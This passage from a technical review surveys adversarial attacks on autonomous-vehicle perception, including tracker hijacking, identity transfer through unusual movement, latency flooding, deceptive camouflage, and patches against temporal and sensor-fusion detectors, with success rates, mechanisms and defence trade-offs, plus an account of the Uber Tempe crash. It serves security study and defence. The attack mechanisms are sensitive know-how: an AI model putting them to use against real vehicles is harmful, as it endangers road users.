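The first physical version, AttrackZone (2022), projected a pattern that took control of an object's box. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack works only in dark surroundings. AttrackZone also assumes white-box access to a tracker that follows one chosen object, whereas driving systems track many objects at once. It is therefore good evidence that a physical pattern can hijack a track, but weak evidence that the attack would work on an autonomous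 vehicle.

*ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attacks the kind of tracker that cars use. The attack needs white-box access to the detector but no knowledge of the tracker's settings. In digital tests on four detectors and four trackers, it succeeded 98.1% of the time and took 2.8 frames on average.

Jia and colleagues' method succeeded against Apollo's tracker only 24.8% of the time with three detectors and 8.3% with a fourth. The method has to remove one box and create another, and these aims interfere with each other. Depending on the balance between them, the car's box tended to disappear, stay where it was or turn into several boxes. The near-perfect result from 2019 may therefore depend on the particular detector, tracker and clips used.

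For the physical test, Ma and colleagues attached a printed patch 74 centimetres square to the back of a saloon car. They filmed the car with a camera set up like Apollo's and ran the videos through Apollo's detector and tracker. The attack succeeded in 77.5% of 40 videos, with 85% success on a sunny rooftop and 70% inside a car park. The tracker worked normally in every video without the patch.

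They then fed the hijacked tracks into Apollo in the SVL simulator, at simulated speeds of 20 and 40 km/h. The car made an unnecessary emergency stop in 91.3% of move-in runs and crashed in 71.3% of move-out runs, for an average attack success rate of 81.3%. Without the attack, the car never crashed or made an unnecessary emergency stop.

The two main rates probably aren't independent measurements of the same thing. In the dim car park, the move-in attack worked in 70% of videos, yet the simulated car stopped in 90% to 100% of the runs based on those conditions. The team may have simulated only successful hijackings. If so, the chance that a patch both hijacks the track and affects the car would be closer to 63%, the product of the two averages. The simulator also received ready-made tracks instead of camera images, so the car's movements couldn't weaken or strengthen the patch's effect.

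### Transferring an identity without a patch

A tracker can also assign a correct bounding box to the wrong track. In December 2025, Wang, Man and colleagues introduced AdvTraj, an attack in which the attacker causes this error by moving in an unusual way near another person or vehicle, while the detector works normally.

The attack works because the tracker chooses the pairing with the best total match, not the best match for each object. Let d be the mismatch between a box and a track's prediction. For attacker a and target b, with tracks A and B, the tracker prefers the wrong pairing when

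d(a, B) + d(b, A) < d(a, A) + d(b, B)

If the attacker rushes toward the target from behind and suddenly slows down, the filter still predicts fast movement and places the attacker's track close to the target. The wrong pairing of tracks and detections can then have the lower total mismatch. If the tracker chooses that pairing, it assigns the attacker's identity and past motion to the target, and the prediction module may extend the wrong path.

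The team tested computed paths against SORT in the CARLA simulator, with full knowledge of how SORT works, and then used the same paths against five other trackers. People also tried simpler versions in front of a real camera, without knowing which tracker would process the video. In the scenario below, pedestrians crossed in front of a stationary vehicle. Each cell gives the identity error rate with the attack, then the rate when two people's paths crossed without an attack.

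| Tracker | Computed path, simulated | Real walkers, similar clothes | Real walkers, different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 100% / 15% | 37.5% / 16% | 37.5% / 16% |
| ByteTrack | 45% / 16% | 37.5% / 16% | 32.5% / 16% |
| OC-SORT | 69% / 15% | 35% / 10% | 40% / 12% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 74% / 15% | 30% / 12% | 32.5% / 8% |
| BoT-SORT | 78% / 12% | 37.5% / 10% | 17.5% / 2% |
| StrongSORT | 77% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

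The highest rate for real walkers in any scenario was 45%. The real and simulated rates aren't directly comparable, because the simulated attack had to exchange both identities to count, while a transfer in either direction was enough in the real tests. CARLA also supplied perfect bounding boxes, whereas real detectors lose people who pass behind each other.

These tests covered nothing after the tracker, so they don't show how a vehicle would react. If two pedestrians are walking side by side at the same speed, swapping their identities should hardly change the predicted paths. The error matters more when one is about to step into the road and the other is walking away. The rates for ordinary crossings show that these mix-ups also happen without an attacker.

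### Slowing the tracker down

Keeping lost tracks takes computing time as well as memory. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that fills the tracker with false tracks until it can't keep up with the camera.

Detectors usually limit the number of boxes they return per frame, which also limits how far an attack on the detector alone can slow the system. But the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for R frames, so false objects in different parts of the picture can accumulate. If the detector returns at most D boxes per frame, the number of tracks can approach R × D, and comparing all of them with D new boxes takes up to

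R × D × D comparisons

With D at 100 and R at 60, that is 600,000 comparisons, compared with 10,000 for 100 tracks.

In Ma and colleagues' tests with YOLO v5 and SORT, the attack raised processing time to 1,082 milliseconds per frame on one graphics card. Their reported slowdown implies a normal time of about 21 milliseconds. The strongest earlier attack, which targeted only the detector, raised it to 411 milliseconds. A car at 30 mph travels 14.5 metres in 1,082 milliseconds, nearly the 15 metres it needs to stop under hard braking.

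The attack assumed white-box access to the detector but not knowledge of the tracker's exact settings. It altered the whole image digitally, and a preliminary version that confined the changes to a patch was also digital. When the team added the measured delays to Apollo in a simulator, the car crashed in 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for the earlier attacks and none without an attack.

*SlowPerception* later extended the idea to physical tests, measuring the delays in filmed scenes and adding them to a simulated driving system that used the tracker with the shortest delay. The car crashed or ran a stop sign in 97% of runs on average. Two earlier latency attacks had no effect in the same comparison. As with ControlLoc, the error came from a physical test, but the researchers tested its effect on driving only in simulation.

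### A camouflage that seems to move

Most attack designers try to make a pattern work equally well from every angle. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) instead describes a fixed camouflage for a vehicle's bodywork that exploits the changing angle. As another vehicle approaches, the pattern shifts the camouflaged vehicle's detected position further to one side, so its tracked path looks like that of a vehicle cutting in.

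In tests on three 3D detectors, the camouflage shifted the detected box by an average of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres over three frames. The prediction module then extended this false motion into the future, producing a path that was off by about 3 metres on average, nearly six times the final error in the box.

The paper's headline figure, hard braking in up to 87.5% of scenes, is the best result from ten small groups of scenes. That group had eight scenes with a van, and the car braked hard in seven of them, but the team had optimized the camouflage on those same eight scenes. In two larger groups, the team tested each camouflage on scenes it hadn't used for the design. There, the average rate of hard braking was 55% with one set of tracking, prediction and planning software and 62% with another.

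"Hard braking" meant a deceleration of at least 3 m/s². That threshold is lower than the 3.4 m/s² that counted as "safe" braking in the stop-sign simulations, although any unexpected braking can be dangerous in traffic. When the team removed the part of the design meant to push the box sideways, the planner still braked hard in 16% of scenes with one set of software and 23% with the other. The intended illusion therefore may not explain all the braking.

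The attack needed white-box access to the detector but no knowledge of the tracker or planner. Ju and colleagues added the camouflage digitally to recorded street scenes, and the planner's braking didn't change the images that followed. The camouflage also transferred poorly between models. On a detector other than the one it was made for, it moved the box by at most 0.13 metres in the final frame.

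### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, had cameras, radar and lidar, and was not under attack. The final report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives an unusually detailed account of how a tracking error can affect braking.

Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash, but its label for her kept changing. Each time it changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. Once a "vehicle" or "bicycle" had kept its label for a moment, the software predicted that it would travel along its lane.

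| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along that lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the SUV |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
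| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software therefore had more than four seconds of detections of someone crossing the road, but never predicted that she would cross. The SUV was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. At about 45 mph, it needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the software's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly braking could build up. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer stop within those limits. The software then held back its response for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms, and the SUV hit her at about 39 mph.

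Besides losing the tracking history, the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The agency's case summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives the probable cause as the inattention of the safety operator, who was looking at a phone. Uber's weak safety procedures also contributed.

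Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. When the company replayed the sensor data from the crash with a September 2018 version, the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. That version contained other changes too, so the replay doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

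### What the remedies cost

A tracker can reject boxes that are too far from its prediction, a check known as gating. In the filter example, raising the minimum overlap from 0.3 to 0.7 would reduce the largest accepted shift from 0.97 to 0.32 metres. A two-frame hijacking would then produce a false velocity of just under 4 m/s instead of more than 11. But two frames would still be enough to separate the track from the car, because a stricter gate also rejects the real car after a smaller drift. The stricter gate would also reject more ordinary detections, especially when a car brakes suddenly or its box fits badly.

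Reducing the filter's velocity gain has a similar drawback. With a gain of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the single 0.3-metre shift would add only 0.45 m/s, but the tracker would also take longer to recognize a real car cutting in. StrongSORT is more selective, giving less weight to detections with low confidence. In the AdvTraj tests, it resisted almost all the real walkers, but not the computed paths. It made little difference against ControlLoc, perhaps because the false boxes had high confidence. That attack succeeded 97.5% of the time against StrongSORT, compared with an overall average of 98.1%.

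Matching by appearance as well as position helps when objects look different. With BoT-SORT, different clothes cut the success rate of the real walkers from 37.5% to 17.5% in the crossing scenario. But when two people overlap in the image, each box contains part of the other person. Wang, Man and colleagues found that DeepSORT, which relies mainly on appearance, confused identities in 22.5% to 40% of ordinary crossings. Appearance matching should help even less against hijacking, because the shifted box still contains much of the same car. It also takes extra computing time, which leaves less spare time to absorb a latency attack.

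Requiring fewer consecutive detections to create a track would shorten the time that a car is missing after its track is hijacked. Reducing H from 6 to 2 cuts the gap from 0.2 to 0.07 seconds at 30 frames a second. But a phantom that appears independently in 30% of frames would then get a track after about half a second on average, instead of 65 seconds. A new track also starts without a reliable velocity, so the planner may have the car's position before it has its speed. The empty track still remains until it has gone R frames without a matching detection.

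Reducing R removes that track sooner and limits the number of false tracks in a latency attack, but it makes hiding attacks easier. SlowTrack tested other settings, such as the confidence threshold, and found none that fully stopped the attack. A fixed limit on the number of tracks would cap the delay more directly, but on a crowded street the tracker might have to drop real pedestrians.

Uber's remedy is to keep an object's history when its label changes. This avoids discarding useful evidence, but it depends on the tracker having matched the right object. After an identity transfer, the history belongs to a different object, and keeping it prolongs the error.

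## Detectors that combine several frames

A tracker keeps only a few numbers for each object, such as its position, speed and identity. A detector with temporal fusion keeps images or internal features from earlier frames, which hold far more detail. If a van hides most of a cyclist in the newest frame, the detector can still use what the camera recorded half a second earlier. An adversarial pattern in the newest frame also has to outweigh the older evidence, unless the older frames contain the pattern too.

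### How earlier frames enter the detector

The simplest way to combine frames is to give the network several images at once. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) studied a network that takes four images, spaced half a second apart. Separate branches extract features from each image, later layers combine them, and the network outputs bounding boxes for only the newest image. Because the camera moves, a parked car occupies different pixels in each image, and the network has to learn to match the car's positions across images.

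Many newer detectors make this matching easier by converting the features from all the cameras into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a grid that represents the ground around the car as seen from above. *BEVFormer*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), uses a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre wide, that extends 51.2 metres from the car in each direction. Each cell holds features that describe what the cameras capture there, rather than a finished label.

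The detector can then correct for the car's own motion. At 30 mph, the car moves 6.7 metres in half a second, or 13 cells. Shifting the old grid by that distance puts a parked car in the same cell in both grids. Another car that is moving still ends up in a different cell, so BEVFormer learns where to look around each cell for related features.

Once the grids line up, the detector can stack them. BEVDet4D, for example, combines features from the current frame and one recent frame. Each extra grid adds computation, and anything older than the stack is lost. BEVFormer instead stores a single grid and updates it at each step:

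new grid = F(current images, previous grid aligned for the car's motion)

The previous grid already includes information from the one before it, so some information from much older frames can remain. This works like the memory of a recurrent network, which passes its internal state from one step to the next. *TBP-Former* (2023) describes recurrent networks as powerful but slow, because they can't process frames in parallel. It lists two alternatives: convolution over stacked grids, and attention, which learns how much weight to give each part of the earlier frames.

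### What history adds without an attack

Most tests of these detectors use nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives with two labelled frames a second. Its detection score, NDS, runs from 0 to 1:

NDS = (5 × mAP + sum of (1 − error) over five error types) / 10

The errors cover position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes, and each is capped at 1. On nuScenes, mAP matches detections to objects by their distance on the ground, not by how much their boxes overlap.

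Li, Wang and colleagues compared BEVFormer with a static version that ignores earlier frames. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives scores for two more detectors with and without earlier frames.

| Detector | NDS, without / with history | mAP, without / with history |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 0.448 / 0.517 | 0.375 / 0.416 |
| BEVDepth / BEVDepth4D | 0.406 / 0.484 | 0.333 / 0.361 |
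| BEVDet / BEVDet4D | 0.377 / 0.457 | 0.299 / 0.322 |

Using earlier frames cut BEVFormer's average velocity error from 0.802 to 0.394 metres a second. By the NDS formula, that accounts for about 0.041 of its 0.069 gain, or 60%. Finding objects more reliably, as measured by mAP, accounts for another 30%. Among objects less than 40% visible, BEVFormer's recall (the share of real objects that it found) was more than 6 percentage points higher than the static version's.

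In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) measured an NDS of 0.546 for GeoBEV, a stronger recent camera-only model. They didn't compare it with a version that uses no earlier frames, so it isn't clear how much those frames contribute to the score.

Using earlier frames also helps against disturbances that nobody designed. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested 33 BEV models under varied conditions and reported in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* that extensive use of temporal information made models significantly more robust. However, an attacker can design a pattern that takes the earlier frames into account.

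### An early test with four frames

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested whether using earlier frames is in itself a defence against attacks. They used full access to their four-frame network to design a universal patch, meaning one pattern for all scenes, that covered about 1% of the image. The patch reduced average precision for cars from 74.8% to 13.6% on KITTI, another public collection of street recordings, and from 73.2% to 6.2% on nuScenes.

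The patch was digital and kept the same place and size in the image, like a sticker on the windscreen rather than a pattern on a parked van. It also made the network report cars that weren't there. These false detections lower average precision too, so the drop in average precision doesn't show what share of cars the patch hid.

To find out which frames mattered, the team attacked different sets of frames, using faint noise over the whole image instead of the patch. Noise in all four frames cut precision on KITTI to 2.1%. Noise in the oldest frame alone was the weakest attack and left precision at 58.5%, even when the team designed the noise for that frame. The frames just before the current one had the most influence. Attacking only the current frame was significantly weaker than also attacking recent frames, so the clean frames preserved some useful evidence.

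The team also tried adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. It then designed new universal patches against the retrained networks.

| Data and training | Precision for cars, no attack | With a new patch |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, ordinary training | 74.8% | 13.6% |
| KITTI, trained on patches | 66.5% | 52.2% |
| KITTI, trained on noise | 62.8% | 42.8% |
| nuScenes, ordinary training | 73.2% | 6.2% |
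| nuScenes, trained on patches | 74.0% | 61.9% |
| nuScenes, trained on noise | 72.2% | 3.5% |

Training on patches protected well against new patches but somewhat lowered precision on clean KITTI data. Training on noise gave the nuScenes car model no protection against the patch, although it helped on KITTI. The retrained networks also remained vulnerable to noise designed for a single sequence, which is harder to use on a real road than a universal pattern.

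The study can't show whether the earlier frames made the network more or less robust, because the team didn't attack a single-frame version of it. The team did train versions with three and two input frames, which reached 63.1% and 52.2% precision respectively on clean nuScenes data. The paper concludes that a longer history improves robustness, but it gives no attacked scores for the shorter versions. It also states that the attack became weaker as the input got shorter, which seems to suggest the opposite.

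### Passing disturbances and lasting objects

Earlier frames can only dilute an attack if they are clean. Suppose, as a simplification, that the evidence for an object is a weighted average of the stored evidence and the newest frame:

new evidence = (1 − a) × stored evidence + a × newest frame

If a is 0.3, a disturbance in a single frame supplies 30% of the evidence. After one more clean frame, its share is down to 21%. A printed pattern, however, is in every frame from the moment the camera can resolve it. After k frames its share is

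1 − (1 − a)^k

which is 83% after five frames and 97% after ten. By then the clean history has almost gone.

Xie, Li and colleagues tested both situations, with digital attacks that used the detectors' internals. For BEVDet4D and BEVDepth4D, they altered the current frame and left the earlier one clean. For BEVFormer, which updates its grid continuously, they altered every frame. The scores below are averages over several kinds of attack. The last column compares each with the detector's clean score, but only approximately, because the team measured clean scores on the full validation set and attacked scores on a small subset.

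| Detector and frames attacked | Attacked NDS, without / with history | Share of clean NDS kept, without / with history |
|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, current only | 0.107 / 0.159 | 28% / 35% |
| BEVDepth, current only | 0.149 / 0.214 | 37% / 44% |
| BEVFormer-Small, all | 0.132 / 0.159 | 50% / 33% |
| BEVFormer-Base, all | 0.159 / 0.145 | 38% / 28% |

The detectors that used history kept more of their score when an earlier frame was clean. They kept less when every frame was attacked, and BEVFormer-Base scored lower than its own single-frame version despite a much higher clean score. The team concluded that clean history reduces an attack's effect, but that errors can accumulate when the attack continues.

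The first half of that conclusion needs qualifying, because clean earlier frames didn't help BEVDet4D recover many of the objects lost to the attack. Its NDS under attack was 0.052 higher than BEVDet's, but its mAP was only 0.014 higher (0.077 against 0.063). The mAP difference accounts for about an eighth of the NDS difference. The rest came from smaller errors in properties such as velocity for the objects that the detector still found.

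The damage to BEVFormer-Base came mostly from attacks that changed pixels throughout the image, which a printed object can't do. With patches alone, history no longer improved the model's scores as it had on clean images, but it barely lowered them. The model scored 0.169 with history and 0.178 without it when the patch targeted the object's label, and 0.191 in both cases when the patch targeted the object's position.

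The team also measured how far continuous attacks pushed the features in BEVFormer's grid from their clean values. The error rose from 0.11 in the first frame to 0.27 in the third, then stayed between 0.22 and 0.28 up to the eleventh. This levelling off is what would be expected from the weighted average. When only the eleventh frame was attacked, the error in that frame was 0.16, compared with 0.22 under continuous attack. The measurements stopped at the eleventh frame, so they don't show how long an error remains in the grid after an attack ends.

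### One pattern that has to work in every frame

Xie, Li and colleagues could create a new alteration for each frame, but a single printed pattern has to work at every distance and angle in the frames the detector combines. Using earlier frames can therefore help against a printed pattern even when the pattern appears in all of them.

In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked detectors with digital patches that stayed fixed to objects as the camera moved. The patches covered about 5% of each object's box. The team compared BEVFormer with DETR3D, a similar detector that has no bird's-eye-view grid and does not use earlier frames. When the team designed new patches for each frame, the two detectors scored about the same under attack. When each object kept one patch for a whole sequence, BEVFormer's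 nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) fell from 47.9 to 35.0 out of 100, and DETR3D's fell from 42.2 to 28.3.

The team attributed BEVFormer's better result to its history. A BEV grid without history seemed to be a weakness. With the same kind of lasting patch, BEVDet fell from 37.2 to 12.7, while FCOS3D, which processes each camera image separately, fell only from 37.7 to 20.6. A grid that covers all the surrounding space gives an attack more places to create errors. A different attack on BEVFormer produced strong responses in empty areas of its grid, which led to many false detections.

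DETR3D and BEVFormer differ in more than their use of history, so the team also compared more similar pairs. Under the lasting patch, BEVDet scored 12.7 and BEVDet4D 17.5, while static BEVFormer scored 30.3 and full BEVFormer 35.0. The team took this as confirmation that history strengthens detectors against such patches. But detectors with history also score higher on clean data, by about 8 points for BEVDet4D in Xie, Li and colleagues' figures and 7 for BEVFormer in its original paper. History still helped under attack, by about 5 points in both pairs, but these results don't show that it made the attack less damaging.

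BEVDet4D's lead over BEVDet was also about 5 points in Xie, Li and colleagues' test, where the earlier frame was clean. The attacks differed in strength and design, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, if a clean earlier frame were a powerful defence, the lead in that test should have been clearly larger.

### Objects that stay in the scene

A pattern can hide an object without being on it. *SABER* describes patterned cylinders, two metres tall and 60 centimetres wide, that stand beside vehicles and disrupt their detection. Li, Xiang and colleagues inserted the cylinders digitally into nuScenes recordings and kept each one fixed in the scene, so it appeared at the correct size and angle in every camera and every frame. To remove most of the effect of the cylinders blocking the view, they first placed plain grey cylinders in the same positions and counted only the vehicles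 that the detector still found.

The patterned cylinders hid 45.4% of these vehicles from BEVDet and 43.8% from BEVDet4D. Under a stricter definition of a correct box, they hid 55.5% from BEVDet and 58.6% from BEVDet4D. The extra frame that BEVDet4D uses gave practically no protection, presumably because it contained the cylinder too.

BEVFormer lost only 24.5% of the vehicles. Its use of earlier frames may not be the reason, because it also uses larger images and a different network, and the team trained the pattern for it with fewer cylinders per image. GeoBEV lost 44.7%, about the same share as BEVDet, despite its much higher score on clean images.

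These tests used up to 15 cylinders at once, each 10 centimetres from a vehicle. In a separate test on BEVDet, a single cylinder at a random position hid 17.5% of vehicles. The attack was also weaker at close range, hiding 36.6% of vehicles within 20 metres and 78.1% of those between 20 and 40 metres. A printed cylinder could disrupt BEVDet in photographs of real scenes, but BEVDet doesn't use earlier frames, so the physical test doesn't cover temporal fusion.

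Another experiment separates the effect of the current image from that of earlier frames. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) used full access to each detector to design a patterned traffic cone that would evade detection. They inserted it digitally into nuScenes recordings, 6.5 metres ahead of the car, at 181 positions where the detectors had found a plain cone. BEVFormer also processed the previous 17 to 22 frames, or roughly ten seconds. They then changed the cone in those earlier frames while keeping the current image the same.

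| Current image | Earlier images | BEVFormer's confidence in the cone | Cone hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cone | Plain cone | 0.793 | 0% |
| Patterned cone | Plain cone | 0.239 | 71% |
| Patterned cone | Patterned cone | 0.103 | 86% |

A cone counted as hidden when the confidence fell below 0.3. The plain cone in earlier frames left evidence in the grid, which kept the cone visible in 26 positions where it was hidden when all the earlier frames had the pattern too. But the current image alone caused about 80% of the total drop in confidence, and BEVFormer usually missed the cone even when all the earlier frames showed it plain. BEVFormer behaved roughly like the weighted average with a = 0.8, although a detector's confidence isn't a simple average.

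Cui and colleagues also tested whether accounting for memory helps an attacker. One version of their design process adjusted the cone's colours according to their effect on both the current image and the stored grid, while the other ignored their effect through the grid. When the earlier frames also showed patterned cones, accounting for memory lowered the average confidence from 0.125 to 0.103, a small but statistically clear difference. The number of hidden cones rose only from 152 to 155, which could be chance. When the earlier frames showed plain cones, accounting for memory did slightly worse, with an average confidence of 0.239 against 0.229. Accounting for memory therefore helped only when the pattern was present in the earlier frames.

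BEVFusion, which combines cameras with lidar and uses the current lidar scan and nine earlier ones, gave a similar result. Adding a plain cone to the earlier scans as well as the current one raised the detector's confidence from 0.327 to 0.443. Doing the same with an adversarial cone, which differed from the plain one in both shape and colours, changed confidence from 0.191 to 0.180, a difference that could be chance. A test that inserts an object only into the current scan will therefore underestimate how much confidence the attack removes.

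The attack was weaker at longer distances, which limits what these results mean for driving. Cui and colleagues trained another version of the cone to work from several angles and tested it at different distances. BEVFormer's average confidence was 0.068 at 6.5 metres, 0.279 at 8 metres and 0.596 at 10 metres. If the attack is no more effective at 15 metres than at 10, the detector would probably detect the cone by the point where a car at 30 mph has to start braking hard, and a tracker that uses its detections could already be tracking the cone.

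The pattern's training centred on 6.5 metres, so one designed for longer distances might work earlier, as redesigned stop signs did in Wang and colleagues' simulations. It would then also fill more of the detector's frame history before the car had to brake. Cui and colleagues didn't test such a pattern, print the cone or connect the detectors to a simulated car.

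## What lidar, radar and maps change

Earlier frames gave detectors limited protection because they came from the same camera and often showed the same pattern. Lidar instead records an object's shape and distance, but very little of its printed colour. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, though much more coarsely than lidar. A poster that changes only a surface's colours should therefore leave the data from both almost unchanged.

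For this reason, security papers often recommend sensor fusion as a defence, but few test it. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. Only seven attacked a system that combined sensors, while 16 proposed fusion as a defence, generally without evidence that it would stop the attack they described.

### Where the data meet

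A system can combine sensor data at three main stages. Data-level fusion merges raw or lightly processed data, for example by attaching the colours of the matching image pixels to each lidar point. In feature-level fusion, a separate network turns each sensor's data into internal features, and another network combines them, often on a bird's-eye-view grid. In decision-level fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system merges the detected objects. If the camera and lidar detectors both report a car in the same place, the system treats the two reports as one car. Papers use "early" and "late" fusion inconsistently, and the same feature-level design can go by either name.

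Combining the data earlier can improve accuracy, because the network can use weak evidence that a separate detector would discard. But *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) notes that hand-written rules for merging objects that have already been detected are easier for engineers to debug and can include safety rules.

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes another arrangement, cascaded fusion, in which one sensor's detections mark out regions of interest and the networks for the other sensors extract features only from those regions. This saves computation, but if the first sensor misses an object, the other networks may never process the region that contains it.

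### Any one sensor, or all of them

With decision-level fusion, the rule for handling disagreement matters as much as the sensors. Suppose that an attack makes the camera's detector miss a real object 90% of the time, while lidar misses it 5% of the time and radar 20%. Suppose also that an appearing attack makes the camera report a phantom 90% of the time, while lidar happens to report a matching false object 1% of the time and radar 2%. If the errors are independent, three simple rules give these results:

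| Rule for accepting an object | Real object missed | Phantom accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor is enough | 0.9% | 90.3% |
| Two of the three must agree | 21.7% | 2.7% |
| All three must agree | 92.4% | 0.02% |

If any one of the three sensors can confirm an object, a hiding attack has to fool all three, but an appearing attack has to fool only one. If all three must agree, the reverse is true. Requiring two of the three to agree avoids both extremes, but it still misses the real object in about a fifth of cases, mainly because radar often misses it even without an attack.

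A network that learns how to combine the sensors has no such explicit rule. It weighs the evidence instead, which can work better or worse than a rule. In a simplified example, the odds that a pedestrian is present start even and are multiplied by the odds from each sensor. If lidar indicates a 95% chance (19 to 1) and the camera 10% (1 to 9), the combined odds are 19 to 9, or 68%. If an attack lowers the camera's figure to 1%, the combined chance falls to 16%, although the lidar data haven't changed. A system that recognized the camera as unreliable and ignored it would stay at 95%. Fusion can therefore do worse than lidar alone when the network treats the attacked camera's output as good evidence that nothing is there.

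### Obstacles and signs

Lidar is most useful for solid obstacles. The patterned T-shirt that hid pedestrians from Wang and colleagues' camera-based detectors wouldn't stop laser pulses from reflecting off the wearer. The lidar detector might not label the shape as a person, but the planner should brake for any object of that size in the lane.

A sign's meaning is in its colours and lettering, which lidar captures poorly. Lidar can detect a flat plate on a pole, and perhaps the plate's outline at close range, but it can't reliably distinguish a 25 mph limit from a 45 mph limit. A traffic light has the same shape whether it is red or green. A car with several lidars and radars may therefore depend on its cameras alone to read signs and lights.

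Lidar can help reject some false signs. The stop sign that Nassi and colleagues showed on a television had no plate of its own, so a system that checked for one could have ignored it. A printed poster on a board is harder to reject this way, because the board is a real flat object.

The main second source for signs is a stored map that lists each sign's position and type. A map can include the positions of traffic lights too, so the car knows where to look and can slow down if it can't find one, but it can't supply the light's colour. Traffic can also provide clues. If cars are crossing the junction ahead, for example, the light facing the car is probably red.

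### When the map is out of date

Suppose a car stops whenever its map shows a stop sign or its camera detects one, and a pattern hides the sign from the camera on 60% of approaches. The attack then matters only where the map lacks the sign. If one sign in 100 is missing from the map, the car misses 0.6% of stops on average. But an attacker can choose which sign to target. If workers put up a stop sign last week, the map may not include it yet, and the car would then miss 60% of stops there.

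An old map also causes the opposite error. If the council has removed a sign that is still on the map, the car stops for no visible reason, which the driver behind may not expect. Designers could avoid this by letting the camera override the map, but then a hiding attack would work on mapped signs too, because the camera detects neither a hidden sign nor a removed one.

Lidar could help tell these cases apart. If it still finds a plate at the mapped position, the sign is probably still there, and that is a reason to trust the map over the camera. This wouldn't help with a speed limit that changes during roadworks, where the plate stays but the number differs.

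The car also has to locate itself on the map. Khan, Islam and Hasan point out that false satellite-positioning signals can corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its position. A large enough error would make the car use the wrong part of an accurate map.

### Attacks on one sensor at a time

Early results favoured fusion, which combines camera and lidar data. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built four versions of the YOLOv4 detector and tested them on 202 frames from Waymo's public driving data. Without an attack, the two fused versions had a mean average precision of 0.361 and 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for lidar alone. When the team altered only one sensor's data, the fused detectors usually kept more of their accuracy than the single-sensor ones.

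Training the better fused detector on altered images cut its mAP on clean data from 0.361 to 0.200. Such training often made the fused detectors weaker against attacks on the same sensor, and it could also make them more vulnerable to attacks on the other one. Training on attacks against both sensors avoided many of these problems but made the detectors only slightly more robust.

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021), Tu, Li and colleagues from Uber's self-driving research group digitally placed an object on the roofs of cars in recorded scenes. They used one design for every car in a dataset, and chose its shape and colours to make a camera-lidar detector miss the car underneath. The object appeared in both sensors' data in every test, but the team varied which sensor it was designed to affect. The scenes came from KITTI and XENITH,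 a larger dataset recorded by a fleet of self-driving cars.

| Detector and design of the object | Cars hidden, KITTI | Cars hidden, XENITH |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar-only detector, designed against lidar | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Fused detector, random object | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Fused detector, designed against lidar | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Fused detector, designed against camera | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Fused detector, designed against both | 32.8% | 43.2% |

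Adding a camera made the detector much more resistant to an object designed against lidar, but it also gave the attacker an easier target. On XENITH, the best attack on the fused detector hid almost twice as many cars as the lidar attack hid from the lidar-only detector. These results probably overstate the danger somewhat, because a detection counted only if its box overlapped the car by more than 0.7.

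The same object also caused the detector to report nonexistent cars far down the road. The detector attached camera features to lidar points on the same line of sight, so colours on a nearby roof could affect points far behind it. Small timing differences between the sensors make this worse, because a lidar scans continuously while a camera captures a whole image at once.

Tu and colleagues then trained the detector on attacked examples and added a step that smooths its image features. On XENITH, this cut the share of cars hidden from 43.2% to 3.6% and lowered precision on clean data by less than one percentage point. The share of attacks that created a false object fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%, because the faulty matching between pixels and lidar points remained.

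### Camera patches against fused detectors

A printed patch is cheaper than a specially shaped object, and it doesn't change the lidar data. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested whether such patches could still defeat six camera-lidar detectors. They first measured which parts of the image most influenced each detector. In four detectors, these parts were mostly on the objects themselves, but in the other two they covered the whole scene, including empty road.

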